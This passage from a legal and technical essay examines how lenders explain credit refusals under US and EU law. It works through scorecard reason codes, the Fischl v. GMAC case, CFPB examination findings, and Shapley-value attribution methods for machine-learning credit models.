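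This approach has an advantage over a purely causal account. Even an accurate description of a model that penalises age does not address whether the lender should use age, which may be what the applicant most wants to contest.

A good justification need not be the real reason. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of their postcode, which closely tracks ethnicity. The applicant also has a modest income and a short credit history, and the lender writes a persuasive letter citing only those. Everything in the letter could be true, and the applicant would never learn about the postcode. The Vienna court had a similar worry in CK's case, where it thought the right of access would be "meaningless and useless" if companies could supply incorrect information.

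The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. An appeal court can test a judge's written reasons against the law and the evidence, however the judge actually reached the decision. A lender usually has no obligation to lend, so its reasons can rarely be tested against a legally correct answer. The lender can also rerun its model on altered data to find out what changes the decision, which nobody can do with a judge.

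Philosophers disagree about what a justification has to cover. Huang and Grote think it concerns whether a model is fit for use on everyone it assesses, so it need not address one applicant's refusal. They cite Dishaw (2025) for the opposing view that it must give the reasons for the particular decision. Only Dishaw's view would require the lender in the example to mention the postcode.

Górski would still have staff look for the cause of a decision by examining the model with technical methods, and then put the results in terms that consumers can act on. Górski also accepts that language models could draft convincing justifications containing false statements, and suggests supporting the models with a layer of expert-written rules. But if persuasiveness is the standard, a lender has little incentive to check that its justification matches what the model did.

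The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment largely settles what an explanation must do, at least under the GDPR. An ordinary person must be able to understand the explanation and argue with it, as Górski wants, and it must describe what the company "actually applied". If mechanistic evidence has a role here, it is mainly to establish that the explanation meets the second condition.

The US and European duties differ most on whether the applicant can understand the reason and challenge the decision:

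| Test | United States (ECOA and Regulation B) | European Union (GDPR and Consumer Credit Directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | The creditor must give the principal reasons; a low score is not enough. | The company must explain which personal data it used and how it reached the result, but need not single out principal reasons. |
| Is it accurate? | Reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored. | The GDPR explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied; an authority or court can examine material claimed as a trade secret. |
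| Can the applicant understand it? | The creditor need not say how or why a factor counted. | The explanation must be clear and intelligible; a formula or a list of every step will not do. |
| Can the applicant use it? | The reasons may reveal an error or suggest an improvement, but the applicant has no right to human review. | The applicant can seek human intervention and challenge the decision; the company may show what would have changed the result, but no rule specifically requires it. |

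## How lenders derive reason codes from scorecards, and where the codes fail

American and European law both require a stated reason to accurately describe the calculation that took place. This is easy with a scorecard because it adds up points, and anyone with the points table can see how many an applicant lost on each characteristic. But the lender must still decide what to measure those losses against and which phrases to print, and many of the problems with reason codes start with these choices.

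### How a scorecard turns a record into points

To build a scorecard, a developer divides each characteristic into bands, such as using less than 20% of available credit, and counts how many past borrowers in each band defaulted or repaid. A band's weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the percentage of all defaulters who fall in the band divided by the percentage of all borrowers who repaid who fall in it. If 40% of defaulters used nearly all their available credit, but only 10% of those who repaid did, the ratio for that band is 4 and its weight of evidence is about 1.39. If the band for the lowest credit use contains 20% of defaulters and 40% of those who repaid, the ratio is one half and the weight of evidence is about −0.69.

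Logistic regression then gives each characteristic a coefficient, and the developer multiplies its weights of evidence by that coefficient. The coefficients adjust for overlap between characteristics. Borrowers who miss payments also tend to have high balances, so a model that counted both in full would overstate their risk.

The last step is to rescale the results as points. Suppose the coefficient for credit use is 1 and the lender wants every 20 points to mean a doubling of the odds of repayment. The heaviest use divides those odds by four, which subtracts 40 points, while the lightest use doubles them, which adds 20. If the lender starts everyone at 60 points for credit use to keep the numbers positive, the heaviest users end up with 20 and the lightest with 80.

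To explain a refusal, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each characteristic from a benchmark, ranks the shortfalls, and looks up the phrase assigned to the largest. For a shortfall on credit use, the phrase might be "balances too high relative to credit limits".

### Three ways to rank the same shortfalls

The simplest standard is the maximum number of points for each characteristic. Comment 5 in the CFPB's official comments describes two others, both averages. One is the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other is the average among all applicants. This invented scorecard shows the three standards beside the points of one refused applicant:

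| Characteristic | Maximum | Average near the cutoff | Average of all applicants | This applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 80 | 55 | 58 | 20 |
| Payment history | 110 | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Age of file | 90 | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 50 | 40 | 42 | 30 |
| Total | 330 | 240 | 265 | 145 |

If the letter has room for two reasons, they depend on the standard:

| Standard | Credit use | Payment history | Age of file | Inquiries | Reasons in the letter |
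|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 60 | 40 | 65 | 20 | Age of file; credit use |
| Average near the cutoff | 35 | 30 | 20 | 10 | Credit use; payment history |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 25 | 45 | 12 | Age of file; credit use |

Every row uses the same model and applicant, and all the subtractions are correct. Age of file comes first when points are measured against the maximum because hardly anyone has a perfect score on it. Applicants who barely pass are also 45 points short of the maximum, so only 20 of this applicant's 65 missing points separate the applicant from that group. Someone who matched the near-cutoff average on everything would also be furthest from the maximum on age of file and credit use. A lender that measured against the maximum would therefore send many people much the same letter.

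The near-cutoff average comes closest to explaining why the lender refused this application instead of approving it. It also points to payment history, where the applicant may find an error to dispute or a habit to change. But an average may not match any real applicant. If half the applicants near the cutoff had 90 points for age of file and half had none, the average would still be 45. This applicant's 25 points would count as a shortfall even though half of those barely approved had fewer.

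An average of all applicants depends on who applies. If the lender advertised to students, the average for age of file would fall, and an older applicant's letter would be less likely to mention a short file. Comment 5 lets lenders calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it, so a letter may compare the applicant with people who applied years earlier.

The comment accepts other methods that produce "substantially similar" results, but it does not define that term. In this case, a lender that measured from the maximum could point out that measuring from the average for all applicants gives the same two reasons. But the two methods the comment describes give different reasons here, so the same applicant could lawfully receive either letter. Since a creditor does not have to explain how a factor counted, it does not have to say which comparison it used.

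Listing a third reason would remove the disagreement, because all three methods rank credit use, payment history and age of file above inquiries, and Regulation B does not require the reasons to be in order. With dozens of characteristics, however, the methods could still produce different lists of four reasons. The choice of comparison also matters in more complex models. In the simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, it changed the leading reason for about a third of refused applicants.

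### What the codes do well

A scorecard's reasons are exact. The applicant's shortfalls from the near-cutoff average are 35, 30, 20 and 10 points, which add up to the 95-point gap between the two totals. Factors have no shared effects that must be divided between them, so the lender doesn't need to estimate anything. An examiner with the points table, the averages and the applicant's file can redo the calculation by hand and prove that a letter is wrong.

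The codes are also easy to produce. Once the lender has calculated its averages, each letter takes a few subtractions and a lookup in a list of phrases. Applicants with the same points get the same reasons, and a lender can count the codes across thousands of letters. If "recent delinquencies" suddenly became twice as common, the lender could check its data for problems. Letters that staff or a language model wrote individually would be harder to monitor this way.

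This exactness concerns the scorecard's own arithmetic, which can be a crude guide to an applicant's risk because a plain scorecard scores each characteristic without regard to the others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows how much this can matter in simulated data. Taken alone, using less than 20% of available credit had a weight of evidence of −1.71, equivalent to cutting the odds of default by about 82%. Once the rest of the record was known, the same information cut the odds by only about 39% on average for established files and about 11% for files less than four years old. A regression coefficient can shrink the effect, but not more for new files than for old ones. The reason codes would still correctly describe how the scorecard treated an applicant whose risk it had misjudged.

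### The letter to Terry Fischl

In September 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner, applied to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. He earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs, and his credit report gave him an A-1 rating on his current accounts. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), which financed car purchases, refused him in a form letter that gave only one reason, "credit references are insufficient".

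Fischl sued, and the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) gives the actual reasons of GMAC's credit supervisor. The supervisor thought Fischl's credit history was too short and too limited, and in particular that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as those the car would require. Fischl could hardly have worked this out from the letter, since he was paying $564.80 a month on his mortgage and GMAC's system ignored payments on home loans.

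The trial court had accepted the letter because its wording resembled an item on a sample checklist from the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It thought the Board's phrase, "insufficient credit references", suggested that an applicant had too few references, while GMAC's version implied that something was wrong with them. The court held that even if the two phrases meant the same thing, Fischl could not have translated the reason into "concrete criteria". A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that "many things" could come under it. GMAC had given Fischl better reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that these did not make up for the letter and sent the case back to the trial court to consider damages.

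The court also criticised GMAC's "perfunctory reliance" on the checklist and cited an interpretation that the Board put into effect in April 1983. That interpretation contained an early version of the rule against simply ticking the closest item on a checklist, which the CFPB later applied to newer data in Circular 2023-03. In the Board's example, a creditor counts bank references but disregards those from finance companies. Its letter must give "insufficient bank references" as the reason, because an applicant who read "insufficient credit references" might respond by taking out another finance company loan.

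If a stated reason must identify one factor, the decision can be reconciled with the rule, also contained in the Board's interpretation, that a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted. The rule's own example, "length of residence", identifies one factor, while "credit references" could mean their number, their age or the size of the payments. The Justice Department had already taken a similar view in 1979, when it obtained a consent judgment barring the retailer Montgomery Ward from citing "insufficient credit references" without stating in what respect they were insufficient.

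GMAC's staff decided by judgement, without a scorecard. A scorecard would have shown which characteristics lost Fischl the most points, but GMAC could still have described them with the same uninformative phrase.

### One phrase for many characteristics

The reasons in the letter can depend on whether the lender merges characteristics that measure the same behaviour before or after ranking them. Suppose the invented scorecard splits payment history into three characteristics: the number of late payments, the time since the latest one and the amount overdue. The applicant falls 12, 10 and 8 points short of the near-cutoff average on them. If the lender ranks every characteristic separately, all three fall below age of file, which has a 20-point shortfall, and the letter gives credit use and age of file as the reasons. If the lender adds the three together first, payment history has a 30-point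 shortfall and replaces age of file as the second reason.

Comment 5 does not address grouping. Adding related characteristics together before ranking them seems the better practice, because otherwise the letter is less likely to mention late payment when the model measures it in more ways.

A lender can rank a group of variables correctly and still be unsure which reason to write. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes a simulated applicant who owes $16,229 on credit cards and similar accounts with limits totalling $30,809, or 53% of the available credit. The researchers group balance, limit and percentage used because the first two determine the third. This group accounted for the largest part of the applicant's disadvantage relative to approved applicants with similar records.

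It is unclear from the figure for the group whether the reason should be a high balance, a low limit or high use. The reason given affects what the applicant might do, such as pay off debt or ask for a higher limit. The researchers had to check the comparison group's records. Its average limit was similar to the applicant's, at $29,493, but its average balance was $8,089, about half the applicant's. High use was therefore a plausible description, though the researchers did not treat it as established.

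### Reasons that lead to no record

An applicant can use a reason to catch a mistake only if they can find the record behind it. Fischl's credit report mistakenly listed one of his current jobs as a past one and described an account in good standing with the retailer Sears as a mere inquiry. But GMAC had marked the part of its letter about outside sources "disclosure inapplicable", so the letter gave him no reason to think that GMAC had used a credit report.

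The trial court had also excused GMAC's failure to disclose its use of the credit report, because the report contained nothing adverse. It reasoned that GMAC had refused Fischl because of "what was not in the report", namely evidence that he could sustain high monthly payments. The Fifth Circuit disagreed and held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act required the disclosure, since the refusal depended partly on information in the report.

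People with short or thin files often have no bad entry to dispute, because the stated reason is that something is missing. If there is an error, it will be an account that the bureau left out or misdescribed, as with Fischl's Sears account, and the applicant may have to read the whole report to notice it.

Newer kinds of data can make the relevant record even harder to identify. Auto Remarketing's *CFPB gives guidance when using AI & other tools for credit underwriting* quotes the agency's warning that lenders' algorithms sometimes use data from consumer surveillance, and that people might therefore be refused credit for reasons that "they may not consider particularly relevant to their finances". An applicant who reads "purchasing history" in a letter may not know which company recorded the purchases or whether the record is right.

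According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), when a lender refuses a borrower after reviewing their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained that history. Part of the reason is probably that the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice covers information from outside sources. If the applicant supplied the rent records, there would be no outside source to name.

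Colorado's new act may help. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, but the act mentions only the types and sources of the data.

### What examiners found in complex models

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports on examiners' visits to car lenders that use machine-learning models. The examiners looked at how the lenders chose reasons for their notices when a refusal depended on the model's score. The models were much larger than a scorecard, and some had more than a thousand variables.

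The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law. They also had not validated the accuracy of their process for selecting reasons. The examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods. In response, the lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the bulletin came out.

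The examiners established that at least one lender was sending out reasons without having tested whether its method identified them correctly. With a scorecard, that test would have required little more than repeating some subtractions. The bulletin does not report that any particular letter was wrong, so the reasons may have been correct. It is also unclear how many lenders were involved, because the CFPB protects companies' identities by referring to them in the plural even if a finding concerns only one.

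If a lender had 50 phrases for a thousand variables, each phrase would have to cover 20 variables on average. Choosing an accurate phrase is also harder when the lender does not know what a variable contributes. In a separate review of car lenders' models, also in the bulletin, examiners found that lenders kept any variable that appeared to improve accuracy, without requiring an assessment of whether it really did or by how much. Many of the variables were of kinds that lenders have not traditionally used for credit scoring.

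Examiners were also concerned that lenders with so many variables could not easily tell whether some of them, alone or in combination, were proxies for race or another protected characteristic. Reason codes are a weak defence against this, because a letter that cites the variable with the largest shortfall would not reveal that several innocuous variables together act as a proxy for race.

For the duty to validate, the bulletin relied on the 2022 circular, which the CFPB withdrew four months later.

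### What recipients make of the letters

There is little evidence on whether applicants understand their notices or act on them. The CFPB's examiners checked the lenders' procedures, and the judges in Fischl's case assessed the letter largely against the law's purposes. They also quoted a 1980 law review article by Taylor, which reported that rejected applicants had severely criticised the reason "insufficient credit references" because it left them guessing what would be sufficient. The quoted passage is evidence that some applicants complained, but it does not indicate how many.

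Fischl obtained his credit report on the day the letter arrived, telephoned GMAC for a fuller explanation, and soon borrowed the $12,000 from a local bank at a lower rate than GMAC had offered. Congress had hoped for this kind of competition among lenders, but the stated reason can't have contributed much to it, because it gave Fischl almost no information. He was also determined enough to sue GMAC, so his response is weak evidence of what most people do with a refusal letter.

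Researchers could get better evidence by giving people differently worded reasons for the same shortfall and comparing how many later found the right entry in their file, corrected a real mistake or obtained credit.

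## Dividing a score among the applicant's characteristics

A lender that uses boosted trees or a neural network has no points table to subtract from, so it needs another rule for dividing the score among the characteristics. The usual choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players.

### How the Shapley value works

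To explain a refusal, the calculation compares the refused application with a reference profile that the model would approve. It turns the reference into the refused application by switching one characteristic at a time, and records how the score changes at each step. The changes always add up to the difference between the two scores, but the amount that goes to each characteristic can depend on the order of the switches. The Shapley value averages over every possible order:

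> φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

- φₖ (phi) is the share of the score difference that goes to characteristic k, and n is the number of characteristics.
- S is a set of other characteristics that have already switched to the refused applicant's values, and |S| is the number of characteristics in it. The sign Σ means that the calculation adds up the results for every such set, including the empty one.
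- v(S) is the model's score for an application with the refused applicant's values for everything in S and the reference's values for everything else. S ∪ {k} is the same set with k added, so the second bracket is the change in the score when k switches next.
- The exclamation mark stands for a factorial: 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the characteristics in S come before k.

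Shanklin and colleagues' imaginary applicant has four characteristics, which can switch in 24 orders. The short history changes the score, by 4, only if the high balances have already switched. Four of the possible sets of characteristics that switch before the short history include the balances: the balances alone, with the late payment, with the inquiries, and with both. The first bracket is 1/12 for each of the three smaller sets and 1/4 for the largest. These add up to one half, so the short history's share is half of 4, or 2. With 2 for the balances, 3 for the late payment and 2.5 for the inquiries, the shares add up to 9.5, the whole difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference with none of these marks.

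Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total, a characteristic that never changes the score gets nothing, and two characteristics with interchangeable effects get equal shares. Finally, if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each characteristic's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. For a plain scorecard, the order in which characteristics are switched makes no difference, so the formula reduces to subtracting points.

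The main practical difficulty is the number of scores to calculate, which doubles with each added characteristic. Twenty characteristics require about a million scores for one applicant. A model with a thousand variables, like some that CFPB examiners found at car lenders, would need a shortcut.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, turned the formula into a procedure for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice. All six researchers worked for the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. The procedure has four steps:

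1. Put characteristics that measure much the same thing into one group.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Calculate the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference, and divide it among the groups by Shapley's formula.
4. Give the groups with the largest shares as the reasons.

They demonstrated it on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers, with a neural network that used ten characteristics. They set the limit for approval at a 25% risk of default. Their reference was a constructed applicant at the 75th percentile of each characteristic, whose predicted risk was 1.6%. The table shows, for two refused applicants, how the method divided the difference between their predicted risk and the reference applicant's.

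| Group | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Past-due accounts | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Credit use | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

A negative share means that the model treated the applicant's difference from the reference on that group as favourable.

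The riskier applicant's case shows the value of grouping. When Nair and colleagues divided the score among all ten characteristics separately, the two largest shares went to the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the total amount past due. A letter with two reasons would have described the same problem twice and left out the age of the credit history. A lender can't get a group's share by adding up the separate shares afterwards. The separate shares of the three measures of past-due debt totalled 4.546, slightly more than their share of 4.476 as a group, because grouping removes the steps at which only some of them have switched.

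Grouping also keeps impossible applicants out of the calculation. If the balance switched without the percentage of credit used, the model would score a record whose figures contradict each other. Nair and colleagues warn more generally that mixing two people's values for closely related characteristics can produce combinations unlike anything in the training data, on which the model is unreliable.

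They also wanted lenders to restrict the model itself. In their network, extra inquiries or missed payments could only raise the predicted risk, so the letter would never have to cite a clean payment record as a reason for refusal. They objected to models whose scores jump at fixed thresholds, including tree models and scorecards with bands, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of a threshold can receive very different scores. They acknowledged that the jumps may be small in a model with many trees. The objection is reasonable, but a lender that uses such a model still has to report what the model did.

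### How far away the reference should be

The applicant with a 29.4% risk had only just failed. In log-odds, the applicant was about 0.22 from the cutoff and 3.24 from the reference. So about 93% of the difference that the procedure divided was between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one.

The applicant had made three inquiries in the past year, which accounted for about 1.0 of the difference in log-odds when each characteristic was treated separately. The model's response to inquiries was nearly linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have lowered the log-odds by about a third of a unit, enough for approval. The attribution still ranks the age of the credit history well above the inquiries.

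Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff, for much the same reasons that favour the near-cutoff average for a scorecard. The Wells Fargo procedure permits this choice. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the common practice of using the best or nearly the best value of every characteristic, and the closest point to the applicant at which the model would approve. Using that closest point would show applicants the smallest changes they need. But it would differ for each applicant, which could be hard to explain to customers, and the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from past data.

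### When two facts count only in combination

The equal split stops the lender from counting the joint effect of 4 twice. But even with a well-chosen reference, it also keeps the imaginary applicant's short history and high balances out of a letter that gives two reasons, although correcting either one would remove the whole effect.

Ranking characteristics by the effect of correcting each one alone would put those two first. But this method fails in Shanklin and colleagues' reverse case, where either of two adverse facts is enough for the penalty. For example, a model might add 4 to the log-odds if someone has missed a card payment, a car loan payment, or both. The table compares an applicant who has missed both payments with one whose penalty applies only when both facts are present.

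| | Penalty of 4 needs both facts | Either fact is enough for the penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in log-odds from correcting one fact | 4 | 0 |
| Fall in log-odds from correcting both | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each fact | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so someone who saw only those values couldn't tell whether one correction would remove the whole penalty or have no effect.

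Zest AI's *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells credit models and tools for explaining them, calls Shapley's mathematics the only defensible way to explain machine-learning decisions. It criticises the single-change method, which it calls "drop one", for failing to account for interactions. The either-or case supports this criticism. When the penalty needs both facts, however, the single-change figure of 4 is the correct effect of the credit bureau fixing one mistake, which the applicant may well want to know.

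Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither rule settles what a principal reason is. Ranking by Shapley value makes sense if a principal reason is a factor responsible for a large share of the score difference. Regulation B doesn't require that reading, and the regulation's aim of helping people find errors counts somewhat against it.

Putting the short history and the high balances in one group would solve the problem for this applicant. The Wells Fargo procedure would probably not group them, because it groups strongly correlated characteristics. In the demonstration of the procedure, the researchers highlighted only two interactions, one between two measures of credit use and one between two measures of debt. The measures in each pair were already grouped together, so the demonstration did not test the procedure on a large joint effect between facts that belong in different reasons.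 To avoid the problem, a lender would have to look for such effects in its model and then find a phrase that covers both facts.

### One applicant and two sets of approved borrowers

A lender that chooses a reference near the cutoff must still decide which of the barely approved applicants to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* shows in a simulation how much this choice matters. The researchers grouped the characteristics into six blocks and compared each refused applicant with 50 people whose scores had just passed. They picked the 50 at random in one version, and in the other they picked those most similar to the applicant, measured by how often the model's decision trees put them in the same final groups as the applicant.

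One of those refused was the applicant with $16,229 of revolving debt, which was 53% of the available credit. This applicant also had an account at least 90 days past due and had last missed a payment a month earlier. The total difference in log-odds between the applicant and each set of borrowers was about 1.75, but the calculation divided it among the applicant's characteristics very differently depending on the set.

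| Block | Against random borrowers who barely passed | Against similar borrowers who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit (cards and similar accounts) | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | −0.44 | +0.01 |

The random borrowers also used 53% of their credit on average, so the applicant's credit use hardly stood out. Only about half of them had a delinquency, while all of the similar borrowers did. Of the similar borrowers, 40% had an account at least 90 days late, but they used only 27% of their credit. The leading reason therefore changed from delinquency to revolving credit, even though the applicant and the model stayed the same.

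Both answers are sensible. The random set shows what separated this applicant from borrowers in general who barely passed, and the similar set shows why the applicant failed when others with missed payments passed. A letter with two reasons would give delinquency and the age of the credit history if the lender used the random set, or delinquency and revolving credit if it used the similar set.

That last reason would puzzle the applicant, whose oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had built a rule into the simulated data that made a short credit history less risky at high levels of credit use, and the model had learned it. "Length of credit history" would accurately describe the model, but most readers would assume their history was too short, and the lender would not have to correct them in the letter.

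The researchers chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. But the leading reason also changed for about a third of the 400 refused applicants in each of five simulated populations. The most common change, from delinquency to revolving credit, affected 11% of applicants, and the reverse change affected 5%.

Errors in the model mattered much less than the choice of comparison group. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew the exact formula behind each person's risk and could calculate attributions from it. These attributions and those from the fitted model, calculated with the same comparison group, gave the same leading reason for about 93% of applicants. Even a much more accurate model could therefore change fewer of a lender's letters than a different comparison group would.

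### FinRegLab's tests of commercial tools

When lenders first considered these methods, a more basic worry was whether the available tools could identify the right characteristics at all. Blattner, Stark and colleagues reported tests of the tools in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), which FinRegLab first published in 2022. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools under consumer lending rules.

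They trained models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, including a logistic regression, XGBoost and two neural networks. Seven companies, among them Zest AI, then applied their explanation tools to the models. The researchers added some free tools for comparison, including SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple straight-line model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. Nair and colleagues had ruled out LIME for refusals because a straight line fitted near the refused applicant may be badly wrong for a distant approved one.

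Each tool had to name the characteristics behind individual refusals. Blattner and colleagues checked whether the model also tended to refuse other people with similar values for those characteristics. They then improved the named characteristics and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this with the fall from improving characteristics chosen at random or ones closely correlated with the named ones.

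Some tools did well on both tests, while others did no better than a random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. In a passage that Zest AI quotes, the report says the most accurate tools all used a version of SHAP.

The good tools also largely agreed with one another, especially after the researchers allowed for related characteristics. Many of the remaining differences were in how specific the characteristics were. One tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another mortgage payments 90 days late, but they agreed once both were counted as mortgage delinquency. This is encouraging for reason codes, which already merge such characteristics.

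The tests were fairly easy to pass. Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers could show that the characteristics a tool picked did better than random or correlated ones, but not that they were the most important. They also could not test the step from characteristics to reason codes, because the data supplier had hidden the names of some characteristics.

Testing reasons by improving the characteristics and measuring how far the risk falls can also penalise a method for measuring something else. For the imaginary applicant, correcting the two reasons chosen by Shapley value, the late payment and the inquiries, would lower the log-odds by 5.5. Correcting any of four of the five other possible pairs would lower them by 6.5 or 7. The Shapley reasons therefore look poor on this test, even though the method has divided the score exactly as it should. The problem would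 be less visible in a real model with hundreds of characteristics, most of which barely affect any one applicant.

Zest AI later extended the test to groups of characteristics. It replaced the applicant's values for all the characteristics behind a stated reason with those of approved borrowers and measured how the score changed. Groups are closer to what a letter contains. Zest AI considers its reasons validated, but it was testing its own product.

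### Do the reasons survive retraining?

Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and training often involves some chance. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) examined how much chance alone affects attributions. They used records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from 2005 and trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. The models performed almost equally well. For each model, they ranked the 79 characteristics by the total size of their SHAP values across all accounts.

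The rankings were very similar. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.9775. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Characteristics in the middle of the rankings were much less stable. An indicator that someone had carried a balance in August 2005 took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

The overall figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because it includes characteristics that were almost bound to rank last. An indicator for payments eight months late in April 2005, which applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts, ranked 79th in all 100 models.

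More importantly, Lin and Wang measured which characteristics mattered across all customers, not why the model would refuse any one customer. The characteristics in the middle of the overall ranking were the unstable ones, and one of these may be the main reason for a particular refusal. The results might also differ for other data or other kinds of model.

Lin and Wang advise caution about using an unstable characteristic in a notice, even if it ranks highly. This makes sense if the lender wants to know which patterns in its data are dependable. It is harder to reconcile with the duty to give reasons, because the notice has to describe the model used to refuse the applicant. If that model relied heavily on a characteristic, the lender has to disclose it, even if 99 other models would have given it no weight.

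### When accurate models disagree

Changing the type of model has a larger effect. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets from fields including finance, health care and criminal justice, then compared only the cases where all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of those tested. Each case had ten pairs of models, giving 93,510 comparisons of how two models' SHAP values ranked the characteristics.

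In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.676 for pairs of tree models and 0.415 for a tree model paired with the logistic regression. In 76.8% of pairs, the rankings differed on at least one of the top three characteristics, which are the ones that would appear in a letter.

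For models predicting people's incomes from census data, explanations attributed XGBoost's predictions mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression's to education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana points out that an auditor who saw only the XGBoost explanation might not suspect that sex played a part. The explanation could be accurate and still mislead the auditor, because the relationship field includes "husband" and "wife" and therefore often reveals a person's sex.

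Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions. A logistic regression with a separate term for each characteristic cannot represent an effect that two characteristics have only in combination, but a tree model can. The tree model's Shapley values then divide that joint effect between the two characteristics. If the outcome depends on such combinations, more data will not make the two models' attributions converge.

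This may not account for the whole gap. The models agreed on a yes-or-no prediction, but their scores could still have been very different. One model might put an applicant just over the limit and another far beyond it, and one would expect their explanations to differ. The study also used one program to calculate SHAP values for trees and another, which relies on sampling, for logistic regression. The two programs can treat absent characteristics differently, so part of the gap may come from how the values were calculated.

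A follow-up experiment trained pairs of models on identical data. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed agreed perfectly, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed may have produced the same model again. Training a neural network does involve chance, and 34.4% of comparisons between two neural networks had a correlation below 0.5, close to the 40.1% for linear models paired with trees. A bank that retrains a neural network may therefore considerably change the reasons it gives applicants, even if it keeps the same type of model.

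### Different reasons and different questions

When two models give different reasons for refusing the same person, both can be right. Suppose one bank's model depends mainly on late payments and another's on credit use, and both refuse an applicant with a poor record on each. Regulation B requires creditors to state the factors they actually scored, so the banks' refusal letters should differ. Thackshanaramana proposes treating an explanation as reliable only if several models that agree on the decision also rank the characteristics similarly. This test could show whether a reason reflects a robust pattern in the data, but a bank's letter can be accurate even if other models rank the characteristics differently.

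The applicant may still object that the reason depends on an arbitrary choice of model. A lender with several equally accurate models could choose the one whose reasons sound most respectable. Its letters would accurately describe the model it used, so checking their accuracy would not reveal why it chose that model.

Disagreement between methods applied to a single model is different, because the methods all describe the same calculation. They can still give different results if they answer different questions, as they do for the imaginary applicant.

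| Question | Late payment | Inquiries | Short history | High balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much would the log-odds fall if only this were corrected? | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| How much would the log-odds of an approved applicant with none of these marks rise if only this were added? | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| What is its share if joint effects are divided by Shapley's formula? | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |

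All the figures are correct. On a plain scorecard, the three questions would have the same answer. For a model with interactions, somebody has to decide which question a principal reason should answer, and a more precise calculation won't help them decide.

Zest AI's defence of its methods has the same problem. The company argues that Shapley-based methods analyse the model itself and do not approximate it, which matters because the CFPB's 2022 circular warned lenders about approximate explanations. Shapley values can be calculated exactly for tree models. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* calculated them exactly, and its applicant with the 24-year-old account still had two different leading reasons.

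Some disagreements result from mistakes. If two programs use the same reference, the same groups and the same treatment of joint effects, their figures should match apart from sampling error, and an examiner can investigate if they don't. This check only works if the lender fixed those choices before refusing anyone. Otherwise the lender can try other settings until it gets a reason it prefers, and defend the result as a correct calculation.

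Shapley values depend only on the scores a model gives to different applications. Two neural networks that gave the same score to every possible application would have identical Shapley values for any given reference, even if only one contained a feature for new borrowers close to their limits.

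## Tracing the computation inside a neural network

Researchers can tell apart two networks that always give the same scores only by looking at what each one calculates between its inputs and its output. In a very small network, they can read these calculations from the formula.

### A toy network with one joint reason

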